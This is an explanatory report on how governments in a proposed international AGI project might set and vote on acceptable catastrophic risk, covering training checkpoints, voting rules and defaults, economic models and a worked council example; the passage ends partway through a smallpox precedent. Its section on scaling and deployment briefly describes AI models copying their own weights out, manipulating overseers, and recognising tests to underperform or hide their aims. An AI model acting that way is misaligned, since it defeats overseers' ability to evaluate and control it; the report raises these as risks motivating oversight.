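# How member states of an international AGI project could decide how much catastrophic risk to accept

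## What an international AGI project would have to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all of the work people now do, though researchers define it differently. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a stricter definition in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that ends with a draft treaty. He defines AGI as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. He defines an international AGI project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. No such project exists. The plans for one come from researchers, who disagree even about which countries should belong.

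MacAskill argues that a joint project would keep any single country from controlling the most powerful systems, and that a coalition well ahead of its competitors could slow down. He thinks even pauses of a few months each might do a great deal of good. He also warns that the bureaucracy of a multinational body could make it slow or incompetent. The option to pause helps only if the members agree to use it, so they would have to judge repeatedly whether a system is safe enough for the next step. In this report, the Council is the body in which the member governments vote. Each member votes on the basis of two numbers, even if nobody writes them down. Its risk estimate is the probability it gives to a catastrophe if the project takes the next step. Its risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still approve that step.

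The discussion centres on two kinds of catastrophe. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. In mass-casualty misuse, people use a system to kill on a large scale, for instance by having it help design a new pathogen. MacAskill's draft treaty defines "safe" in terms of these two dangers. Governments have started to name them too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which six governments and a group of AI companies signed on 9 November, covers loss of control as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Either catastrophe could reach people in countries that never joined the project.

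### Scaling and deployment

The Council would face two kinds of decision. Scaling decisions are about whether to start or continue training a more capable system. Deployment decisions are about whether to use a trained system, inside or outside the project.

AGI could be dangerous before it is deployed, whereas most products become dangerous only once customers have them. Governments that concentrated on deployment, as they might with cars or medicines, would therefore act too late. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains why for a project under the US government alone, but the reasoning also applies to an international one. Thieves could steal the weights of a model that the project uses only internally (weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the model). The developers themselves could misuse it. A powerful enough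 model could also copy its own weights to outside hardware before training ended, manipulate the people overseeing it, or speed up AI research until humans could no longer follow what was happening.

Some of these dangers are better established than others. Theft and insider misuse require only a valuable model and a person with bad intentions. A runaway during training requires a much more capable model, and Hastings-Woodhouse calls its fastest version, in which a system improves itself to far beyond human level within hours or minutes, speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. Her case for early checks relies as much on the difficulty of predicting capabilities as on the speed of improvement. Models sometimes gain capabilities that their developers did not predict, and computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model will be able to do.

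In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) similarly argue that auditing finished systems is insufficient, because an advanced system could improve rapidly during training. They want overseers who can abort a run at the first sign of dangerous capabilities.

Member states would also have to decide at what point AI training requires government involvement. That point is usually defined by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations for runs outside the joint facility. MacAskill's draft treaty sets the corresponding threshold for members' own training at 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times higher, and lets the organisation change it. Within the project, members would have to decide how large an increase should trigger a new review. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the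 intervals at which AI companies' safety frameworks called for new tests in 2025: every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) at OpenAI, every fourfold increase at Anthropic and every sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. The interval the Council chose would determine how often it had to make a decision. Over a hundredfold increase, the doubling rule would require six reviews and the sixfold rule two.

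### Four checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point at which work stops unless someone with the authority to do so approves the next step. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes four of them in the life of a single model:

1. **Before pre-training.** The team has finished its plans for the main training run, and the run has not begun. There is no model to test, so the evidence consists of forecasts and of experience with earlier models.
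2. **After pre-training.** The model exists. The team has yet to begin post-training, the stage at which developers tune a model for particular tasks and add safety features.
3. **Before internal deployment.** Staff want to use the model in their own work, for example to speed up research. Approval can be partial, allowing some uses and withholding others.
4. **Before each extension of permissions.** The model would gain access to further systems, data or computing power.

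The first two checkpoints are scaling decisions and the others are deployment decisions. Later decisions are better informed, because a model can be tested only once it exists. But by then the model could do more damage, and refusing to proceed would mean giving up a larger investment. An international project would probably need to add a checkpoint for public release, and perhaps another for publishing the weights, because a developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own machines but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

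In this scheme, the technical team must present a safety case at each checkpoint, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use. The project does not proceed if the team cannot make one, whether because the system is unsafe or because the science is too immature to tell. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following this rule should expect to pause, because full safety cases for systems much more advanced than those of 2025 were not yet possible when she wrote.

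Testing is the weak point because some models can tell when someone is testing them. A model might deliberately underperform or hide its aims, so a good result at the third checkpoint could mean less than it appears to. When tests are inconclusive, leaders who fear that an adversary will overtake them also have a reason to approve the model. For dangers that appear between checkpoints, Hastings-Woodhouse adds an emergency brake that would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once. Increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping it halted.

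### Who would approve

The proposals for joint projects are much less definite about who gives permission. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI, with a global moratorium on everyone else. MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", takes its name and much of its structure from the consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, instead describes a project for "bridge powers", countries that have their own talent and computing resources but cannot individually keep up with the United States and China.

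| Proposal | Who approves further training | Who approves use | Standard of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | No body or voting rule | No body or voting rule | Proof of safety |
| Intelsat for AGI, from Forethought | Members adopt a scaling policy by supermajority | Members, by two thirds of the votes | Extensive testing to "minimise" the risk of losing control |
| Bridge-power partnership, by Abecassis and colleagues | No voting rule | Founding members choose how to share models; no voting rule | A commitment to responsible development |
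| US project, by Hastings-Woodhouse | Expert board, by supermajority | Expert board, by supermajority | Safety case, against limits the board sets |

MAGIC has the strictest standard of the four. Its researchers would start with systems about as capable as the largest of 2023, redesign them until they were provably safe, and only then slowly increase their capability. If the proof failed, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would examine the proof, and their standard changes for the move from narrow scientific tools to general-purpose systems. There they require existing systems to be "sufficiently safe", which is a matter of degree and depends on somebody's risk tolerance. They also concede that the evidence for safer designs was thin. Members who disagreed about whether to continue or wait could therefore all claim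 to be following the plan.

Intelsat for AGI proposes an organisation with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The organisation would hire one or more companies to build the systems. Members would vote in proportion to their investment, and the United States would hold a narrow majority. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but two thirds of the vote would be needed for a list of major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, which company to hire and what limits to place on the values the AI is trained to follow.

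MacAskill's draft treaty covers scaling in one sentence, which says that development will follow a "responsible scaling policy" that members adopt by supermajority. Companies use that name for documents that tie further training to specified safety measures. Members would therefore have a say when they adopted the policy, but an individual training run within its terms would seem to need only an ordinary majority, which the United States could supply alone. This fits the plan's aim, as described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), of giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. But it gives the allies the most control over deployment, and several of the dangers come earlier. How well they could restrain training would depend on what the policy contained, and nobody has drafted it.

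The note also proposes two physical controls. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and the model weights would be encrypted and split among those members, so that two thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. MacAskill intends both controls as protection against an American takeover of the project, but they could also serve for safety. The note leaves open whether a single leader could use a switch without the others' consent. If so, every founding member could shut down running systems, a veto that the voting rules do not give it.

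The plan does not give an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Tests that "minimise" a risk might bring it down to one in ten or to one in a million, and the wording would fit both. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so it would be unfair to read the omission as a deliberate decision against using numbers.

Abecassis and colleagues worry mostly about falling behind. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about half a billion dollars in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and they want a governance structure that can make decisions and commit resources quickly. They warn that lengthy consensus processes have hampered earlier multinational ventures, and they recommend that member states oversee an appointed leadership with freedom to operate. They deliberately leave the remaining choices to the founding members.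 But their preference for speed affects risk, because each checkpoint takes time, and a leadership whose main task is to keep up with the frontier will see that time as a drawback.

Only Hastings-Woodhouse asks for numerical limits on risk. The board she proposes would set acceptable risk thresholds, possibly with a lower tolerance for an irreversible loss of control than for other dangers, but she does not suggest figures.

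### Adequate caution

Unless member states set a number for how much catastrophic risk they will accept, or at least agree on a method for reaching one, nobody can tell whether a voting rule is cautious enough. There are two reasonable ways to define adequate caution, and they can give different answers.

A rule passes the impartial test if it blocks every step that an impartial decision-maker would refuse. Such a decision-maker counts harm to every person equally, whether or not that person lives in a member state. Let *G* be the gain to everyone from taking the step now instead of waiting, *L* the loss to everyone from a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of that catastrophe. The step is worth taking only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently, if *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is 999 times *G*, the limit is one in 1,000.

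The limit on acceptable risk depends on circumstances. If a careless rival outside the project is close to building a similar system, waiting is also dangerous, so *G* rises and an impartial decision-maker accepts more risk. This flexibility is useful in theory, but in a negotiation any member eager to proceed can use it to argue for doing so, because the rival's progress and intentions are hard to check.

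The ceiling test leaves no room for argument because it fixes in advance the maximum probability of catastrophe for the whole project. A rule passes if the combined risk of the steps it approves stays under that ceiling. With a ceiling of 1% and ten equally risky, independent steps, each step may carry a risk of about 0.1%. If each step carried a 1% risk, the combined risk would be about 9.6%.

Nuclear regulation has a similar limit. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that a reactor design show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. But that limit applies to each reactor, so a fleet of 100 reactors exactly at the limit would produce one meltdown a century on average. An AGI project that capped the risk of each model but not the number of models would likewise fail to limit its total risk. A ceiling also leaves out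 benefits. It would allow a pointless step with a small risk, which the impartial test would reject, and it could forbid a step that the impartial test would allow because waiting was worse.

Neither test penalises excessive refusal. A Council that never approved anything would pass both, and would forgo whatever good AGI might do.

### Rules for a decision, and for the lack of one

A project could use three kinds of decision rule. Unanimity requires every member to approve a step before the project takes it. Majority rules require only a set share of the votes, either just over half or a supermajority such as two thirds, and may give some members' votes more weight than others'. With a technical board, appointed experts judge how safe the step is and either advise the Council or make decisions it must follow.

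Each of these also needs a default, which applies when no decision is reached. The default can greatly change how cautious the project is, even under the same voting rule. Suppose a Council has nine members with one vote each and needs a two-thirds majority, or six votes, to pass a motion. If work stops unless the Council approves it, four doubtful members can prevent a training run. If work continues unless the Council halts it, four enthusiastic members can keep it going over the objections of the other five.

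Practical circumstances can also set a default that nobody chose. The later a disagreement arises, the more this default favours continuing. Deadlock before pre-training means the run does not start, but a model already in daily use stays in use while its overseers argue, unless its permission expires on a fixed date.

Intelsat's original voting rules favoured action over delay. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that fourteen kinds of important decision under the 1964 agreements required the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%. For some of them, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. Members took most decisions unanimously,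 and it is hard to know how much the clause mattered. It made sense for satellites, where delay meant late service and lost money. In an AGI project, the same clause would make a system easier to approve after two months of unresolved doubt about it.

MAGIC and Hastings-Woodhouse's project would both stop unless safety had been shown. MacAskill's draft treaty has no clause on deadlock. A deployment that failed to get a two-thirds majority would presumably not happen, but the draft leaves unclear whether training could begin before members had agreed on the scaling policy. Stopping by default is more cautious as long as outsiders stop too, which is one reason MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI both include restrictions on frontier training elsewhere.

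### Where governments stood in late 2026

Governments discuss AI risk far more than they did when Hausenloy and colleagues wrote, and their agreements concern dialogue, testing and oversight. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

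Other efforts include more countries, but none is a joint project to build AGI. In July, 29 states, including Russia and Brazil, signed a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). China describes the organization's purpose as international cooperation and global governance. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The signatories of the Paris declaration promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage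 AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

The two governments with the most at stake still disagree about regulating AI. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

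## Why governments accept different levels of risk

Two governments can vote the same way for different reasons. Suppose one puts the chance that a training run ends in catastrophe at 0.05% and would accept up to 0.1%, while the other puts it at 1% and would accept up to 2%. Both would vote to approve the run, but the first would change its vote if new test results convinced it that the true figure was 1%. A no vote is also ambiguous, since it can come from a high risk estimate or a low risk tolerance.

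Member states may disagree about how large the risk is or about how much risk to accept. Test results, audits and accidents can bring risk estimates closer together, although experts still disagree widely. Experiments cannot settle whether a government should accept a risk of 0.1% or 1%, so when tolerances differ, the voting rule determines whose tolerance prevails.

### When a government would vote yes

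A government can do the same arithmetic as an impartial decision-maker, using only the gains and losses it cares about. Let *B* be the benefit it sees in taking the step now, *L* the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe, and *p* its estimate of the risk. Waiting also carries a risk, so let *q* be the chance that someone outside the project builds a dangerous system first and causes the same loss while the project waits.

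If the project goes ahead, the government's expected result is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. If the project waits, it is −*qL*. The government should therefore vote yes if

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* > −*qL*,

which rearranges to

*p* < (*B* + *qL*) / (*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the government's risk tolerance. It depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*, so the government can estimate how many times larger the loss would be than the benefit without putting a price on a catastrophe.

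| Loss compared with benefit | Tolerance if *q* = 0 | Tolerance if *q* = 0.1% | Tolerance if *q* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,999 times as large | 0.001% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 999 times as large | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 19 times as large | 5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |

A government that considers the loss 999 times as large as the benefit would accept a risk of 0.1% if it saw no dangerous rival. If it thought that waiting carried a 2% chance of the same catastrophe, it would accept 2.1%. Two governments with identical values could therefore accept risks that differ by a factor of 21, and the one more worried about rivals would look reckless to the other. Conversely, the governments in the first two rows differ a hundredfold in how they weigh a catastrophe, but they would accept almost the same risk if both believed that *q* was 2%.

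This may be part of what divides the United States from its allies. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) interviewed Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, for *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. He said he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered. This is Støre's paraphrase, and it fits the formula in two ways. A president who expects China to build AGI carelessly has a high *q*, while one who simply wants the United States to win has a high *B*. Both would vote for more risk, but only the first would become more cautious if he learned that Chinese developers were careful.

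The formula simplifies by assuming that going ahead removes the danger from rivals, when a rival might carry on regardless. Suppose the chance of a rival causing a catastrophe is 2% if the project waits and still 1.5% if the project succeeds. The tolerance of a government in the middle row then falls from 2.1% to about 0.6%. Anyone who justifies a risky step by pointing to a rival therefore has to show how much the step would reduce the danger from that rival.

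It also assumes that the risk stays the same during a delay, though researchers could use a pause to make the system safer. If there is no rival, and a year's delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth but lower the risk to 0.02%, the same government should refuse to go ahead now at any risk above 0.03%, rather than above 0.1%. Delay is most valuable when safety research is moving quickly.

Finally, the formula allows for only one size of catastrophe and uses the government's own valuations of *B* and *L*. A leader facing an election may count a national triumph as a large benefit, and *L* includes harm to people outside the member states only to the extent that the government chooses to count it.

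### How much risk growth could justify

Economists have tried to work out the ratio of loss to benefit instead of assuming it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, weighs the faster growth that AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone. Jones uses simple models to find out which assumptions the decision to stop AI depends on, and he does not offer a final answer on whether to stop it.

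In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that society uses it, and each year of use carries a fixed chance of human extinction. Another year of use brings extra growth, but the expected loss is the extinction risk multiplied by the value of the lives at stake. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. Society should continue using AI as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk is greater than that multiple. At a 1% annual risk the ratio is ten, so society should start using AI, but at 2% the ratio is five, so it should never start.

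When society should stop using AI depends on how fast the value of a year of life rises as people become richer, which in turn depends on what economists call the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, without limit. Society should then use AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption to 55 times its starting level and carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve welfare. Society should then use AI for only four and a half years, which would raise consumption by 57% and carry a 4% risk. Jones says he made up the annual risks of 1% and 2% for illustration, but the drop from 40 years of use at 1% to none at 2% shows how much a small disagreement about risk can matter.

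His fuller model is closer to a Council vote, because society makes a single choice and faces the whole extinction risk at once. In this model, without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting under different assumptions about what AI would bring. The "singularity" is an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite immediately.

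| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, infinite wealth adds little to the acceptable risk, because welfare has a ceiling and fast growth already brings people close to it. Longer lives add much more, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. A government that expects AI to cure cancer could therefore accept several times the risk of one that expects it only to make people richer, even if both value money and life in the same way.

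Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the limit. When Jones reduced the rate at which the singularity model discounts the future, the acceptable risk at a coefficient of 3 fell from 2.6% to 0.9%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counted for more. When the model assumed that AI would also halve the death rate, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. Two governments that both gave great weight to future generations could therefore set very different limits if they disagreed about whether AI would lengthen lives.

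In the formula, if there is no rival, a limit of 1.9% implies that extinction is about 52 times as bad as the benefit is good, and a limit of 35% implies that it is less than twice as bad. Few governments would defend a 35% limit in public. Jones finds it unappealing that, with a coefficient of 1 or less, his model implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth accepting in return for infinite consumption.

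In the model, rich and poor countries would also accept different levels of risk. Poor people gain more from each extra dollar, so a gamble that could make them rich is more attractive to them. With a coefficient of 2 in Jones's equations, a year of life is worth 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, six to someone at the average and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. If AI brings 10% growth, these people would accept annual extinction risks of about 4%, 1.7% and 0.8%. The nine founding members in MacAskill's plan are all rich, so differences in income would probably cause less disagreement among them than in a project that also included poorer countries. A poor country would take the gamble only if it expected a share of the growth, which the model assumes everyone gets.

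Jones lists some factors he left out that would make his figures more cautious. Investment in safety might lower the risk, in which case it could be best to wait until the risk had fallen as far as it would go. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same danger either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse. A government that agreed would accept less risk than the table suggests, but economics cannot settle whether it should agree.

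### Why a group cannot spread the risk

Countries often join together to take on risks that none of them could bear alone. In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson analysed what he called a syndicate, a group that makes a decision under uncertainty and divides the resulting payoff among its members. If the members divide it in the best possible way, the group's risk tolerance is the sum of their individual tolerances. *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues, 1986) derives a similar sum for people who agree about the probabilities but whose preferences economists can combine only approximately.

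In this literature, risk tolerance is an amount of money. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) gives the rule of thumb that a person's risk tolerance is roughly the sum at which they would be indifferent to a coin toss that either pays that sum or costs half of it. If nine countries each had a tolerance of $1 billion, none of them would alone accept a project with an even chance of making $2 billion or losing $1 billion. Together, however, they have a tolerance of $9 billion. If they split the project equally, each country would have an even chance of gaining $222 million or losing $111 million, which is well within its tolerance, so all nine should accept.

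The result does not require perfect sharing. Smith showed that when shareholders hold fixed stakes, a company's risk tolerance should lie between the lowest and highest of the shareholders' own tolerances, each divided by that shareholder's stake. Someone who owns a ninth of a company should want it to act as though its tolerance were nine times their own. Members can also pay one another to agree. Pratt and Zeckhauser considered groups that need unanimous consent to depart from the status quo, and whose members negotiate both which risk to take and how to divide the payoff.

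All of this depends on splitting the loss, as when nine countries each pay a ninth of a financial loss. They could not split extinction, because each would lose everything it would have lost alone. A tenth member would not reduce the harm to the other nine, and no payment could compensate a country that no longer existed. Wilson's sum therefore gives a joint AGI project no reason to accept a greater chance of catastrophe than its members would accept separately.

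Membership might even be a reason for more caution. Suppose a country building AGI alone would consider the loss from a catastrophe 999 times as large as the benefit, and so would tolerate a risk of up to 0.1%. If nine such countries divided the benefit equally while each still faced the full loss, the tolerance of each would fall to about 0.011%. The effect would be smaller for benefits that countries can share without dividing, such as a new vaccine design, and larger for profits or military advantage. A joint project could also reduce *q* by including potential rivals, which would lower its members' tolerance further.

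Pooling risk would still help with smaller losses. Members could share the cost of an abandoned training run, or of compensation after a contained accident, and so afford a bolder research programme than any of them could alone. A Council would need to distinguish these losses from catastrophic risk, which members cannot divide among themselves. Finance ministries have long experience of joint ventures in which having more members justifies taking a bigger risk, and they could easily apply the same reasoning to a catastrophe.

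### What surveys and signatures reveal

Surveys have found that attitudes to risk differ between countries. The largest comparison, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018), asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries how willing they were to take risks and whether they would prefer a sure payment or a lottery. People within a country differed from one another more than the national averages did. A new government could therefore change a member state's risk tolerance by more than the average difference between its citizens and a neighbour's would suggest.

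Attitudes to AI also vary widely. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, published in 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. But public concern does not necessarily make a government cautious. Judging by its citizens' worries, the United States would be one of the most cautious members of a joint project, yet according to Zeff and colleagues, the leaders pressing for global controls see it as reluctant to address the dangers.

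Neither survey measures what a Council would need to know. Choices between lotteries measure how people feel about risking small sums of their own money, and somebody who enjoys a bet may still be horrified by a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction. Concern about AI in daily life includes worries about jobs, privacy and children's use of chatbots. It also combines the two judgments behind a vote, because a person may worry either that a catastrophe is likely or that even a small chance of one is unacceptable.

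Official statements are closer to government policy, but they are about procedures. By 22 September, 21 countries and the European Commission had backed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls for mandatory testing and independent evaluation of models, and asks UN member states to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. It does not specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so a government willing to accept a 1% risk and one that would accept no more than 0.001% could both sign it.

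Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, four of the nine founding members in MacAskill's plan, had signed the statement when it appeared. Stanciuc reported a day later that the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had not signed, nor had China, France or India. Whether a country signed does not clearly show whether it is cautious or bold, because the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement, and France was urging the UN Security Council to take up AI and security.

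Seven weeks later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine signatories, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan. The Canadian version of the text lists six. Australia and Germany, which had signed in September, were not among the nine. Countries sign or hold back for many reasons, including who organised the statement, how much notice they had and what else they were negotiating. The United States and China signed neither document, which does not show whether they think the risk is small, consider it worth taking or dislike this way of dealing with it.

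The Paris text goes further than the September one in some respects. The companies that signed it committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. But the safety standards are to be those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each government can keep its own risk tolerance. That is workable for national regulation, but members of a single project cannot each apply their own tolerance, because the project must either start a training run or not.

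### Numerical limits elsewhere

Nuclear regulators have had to turn "safe enough" into a number. The American limit on large core meltdowns is one in 10,000 years for each reactor design, so engineers can calculate whether a design meets it and regulators can check the result. The limit would be a poor one for an AGI project to copy directly. A meltdown can destroy a reactor without killing anyone outside it, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, whereas the Council would be voting on the chance of mass death or worse. The units also differ, because the nuclear limit is a frequency per year of operation and the Council would approve individual steps.

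AI safety frameworks mostly base their thresholds on capabilities instead. A company names a capability that a model might develop, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and says what it will do if tests find that capability. It might tell the government, strengthen its security or halt deployment. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that many of these thresholds were badly defined. Anthropic had not yet specified the capabilities that would put a model in its fourth safety level, though it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would trigger a response. In its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that companies set their own risk tolerances.

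Capability thresholds are useful because people can test whether a model has reached them. The risk itself is harder to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than any that exist. A model's capabilities only partly determine the risk, which also depends on who can use the model, how well the safeguards work and what the model's goals are. Two governments might therefore agree to pause when a model can design a pathogen, and agree that certain safeguards justify continuing, without discovering that one thinks the remaining risk is 0.01% and the other thinks it is 1%.

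Hastings-Woodhouse describes a report from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, that recommends "intolerable risk thresholds" in eight categories, including deception and models acting autonomously. For her own project, she wants a team separate from the people managing the risks to estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities well before those capabilities reached the level that required a pause. An international project could adopt both ideas. The estimates would help members see whether they disagreed about how large the risk was or about how much risk to accept, but members would still have to choose the limit.

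### An example council

No real Council has declared its members' tolerances, so this example uses an invented council to show the effect of a voting rule. It has nine members with one vote each, and their risk tolerances run from 0.001% (one in 100,000) to 5% (one in 20). These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any country's views, and are deliberately far apart because reasonable-looking assumptions can easily produce such a spread when put into the formula. The third column gives the number of members who would vote yes if all nine agreed on a risk estimate equal to the figure in the second column.

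| Member | Risk tolerance | Votes in favour at that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 8 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 7 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 4 |
| 7 | 1% | 3 |
| 8 | 2% | 2 |
| 9 | 5% | 1 |

The effective limit of a voting rule is the highest agreed risk estimate at which a training run would be approved. Under unanimity, the limit is 0.001%, the tolerance of the most cautious member. A two-thirds majority needs six votes, which puts the limit at 0.1%. A simple majority needs five, which puts it at 0.2%. If the members agreed that a training run carried a 0.15% risk, members 5 to 9 would vote for it, so it would pass by a simple majority but fail under the other two rules.

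If a motion needs *k* votes, the effective limit is the *k*th highest tolerance on the Council. Members far from that position have no influence on it, so Member 9 could raise its tolerance from 5% to 50% without changing any of the three limits. The mean tolerance, by contrast, is almost 1%, five times the simple-majority limit, mainly because of the two members with the highest tolerances. Adding up the tolerances, as if Wilson's result for money applied to catastrophes, would give 8.9%, a risk that every member would refuse.

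In this example, the two-thirds limit is twice as strict as the simple-majority limit, and the unanimity limit is 100 times stricter again. These gaps depend on the invented figures. If member 1 had a tolerance of 0.05%, unanimity would produce a limit of 0.01%, only ten times stricter than the two-thirds limit.

Beliefs about rivals can matter more than any of these rules. Suppose the tolerances in the table assume no outside danger, and all nine members then conclude from intelligence reports that waiting carries a 2% chance of the same catastrophe. Every tolerance rises by about two percentage points. The effective limit becomes 2.0% under unanimity, 2.1% under two thirds and 2.2% under a simple majority, so the choice of rule hardly affects the result. The most cautious member would now approve a risk 2,000 times greater than before, even though its values had not changed.

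The reports would raise the limit even if only member 1 believed them. Its tolerance would rise to just over 2%, moving it from the most cautious member to the second most risk-tolerant. The limit would rise from 0.001% to 0.01% under unanimity, from 0.1% to 0.2% under a two-thirds majority, and from 0.2% to 0.5% under a simple majority.

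## Requiring every member to agree

If the example council needs all nine votes to start a training run, the most risk it can accept is member 1's tolerance, 0.001%. Admitting a tenth country could lower that limit but never raise it.

Governments often accept a unanimity rule. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, estimates that about 35% of intergovernmental organisations used unanimity in the decades after the Second World War. Unanimity is more common in small organisations and in security organisations such as NATO. ITER, the fusion energy project whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union, requires it for the budget and for choosing a director-general. States join such bodies more readily because nobody can outvote them, and they comply better with the decisions,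 but reaching those decisions is slow.

### When the vote is on stopping

Suppose instead that a training run is under way and will continue unless all nine members vote to stop it. Each member votes to stop once the agreed risk estimate exceeds its tolerance. Member 1 does so at 0.001%, but the run continues until member 9 agrees, at 5%. The effective limit is therefore 5,000 times higher than when the Council needed unanimity to start a run, although the members and their tolerances are the same. Adding a tenth member could raise this limit but not lower it.

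Few governments would knowingly write a rule that lets work on a dangerous technology continue until every member agrees to stop it. But they could easily end up with one by requiring consensus for all decisions, including decisions to stop, and by granting permissions with no end date.

### The smallpox stocks

Something close to this has happened with smallpox, which killed about 30% of the people who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) led the vaccination campaign that ended its natural spread in 1977. Since the early 1980s, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have had permission to keep the virus. Governments that want to destroy these stocks fear an accident or theft, now that most people are unvaccinated. Those that want to keep them say researchers need the live virus to develop drugs, in case another country or a terrorist group has a secret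 supply.

A WHO scientific committee recommended in 1990 that the laboratories destroy the smallpox virus by the end of 1993. The experts later confirmed their recommendation unanimously, according to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011). But in 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, set a date of June 1999 and required another vote before the laboratories could destroy the virus.

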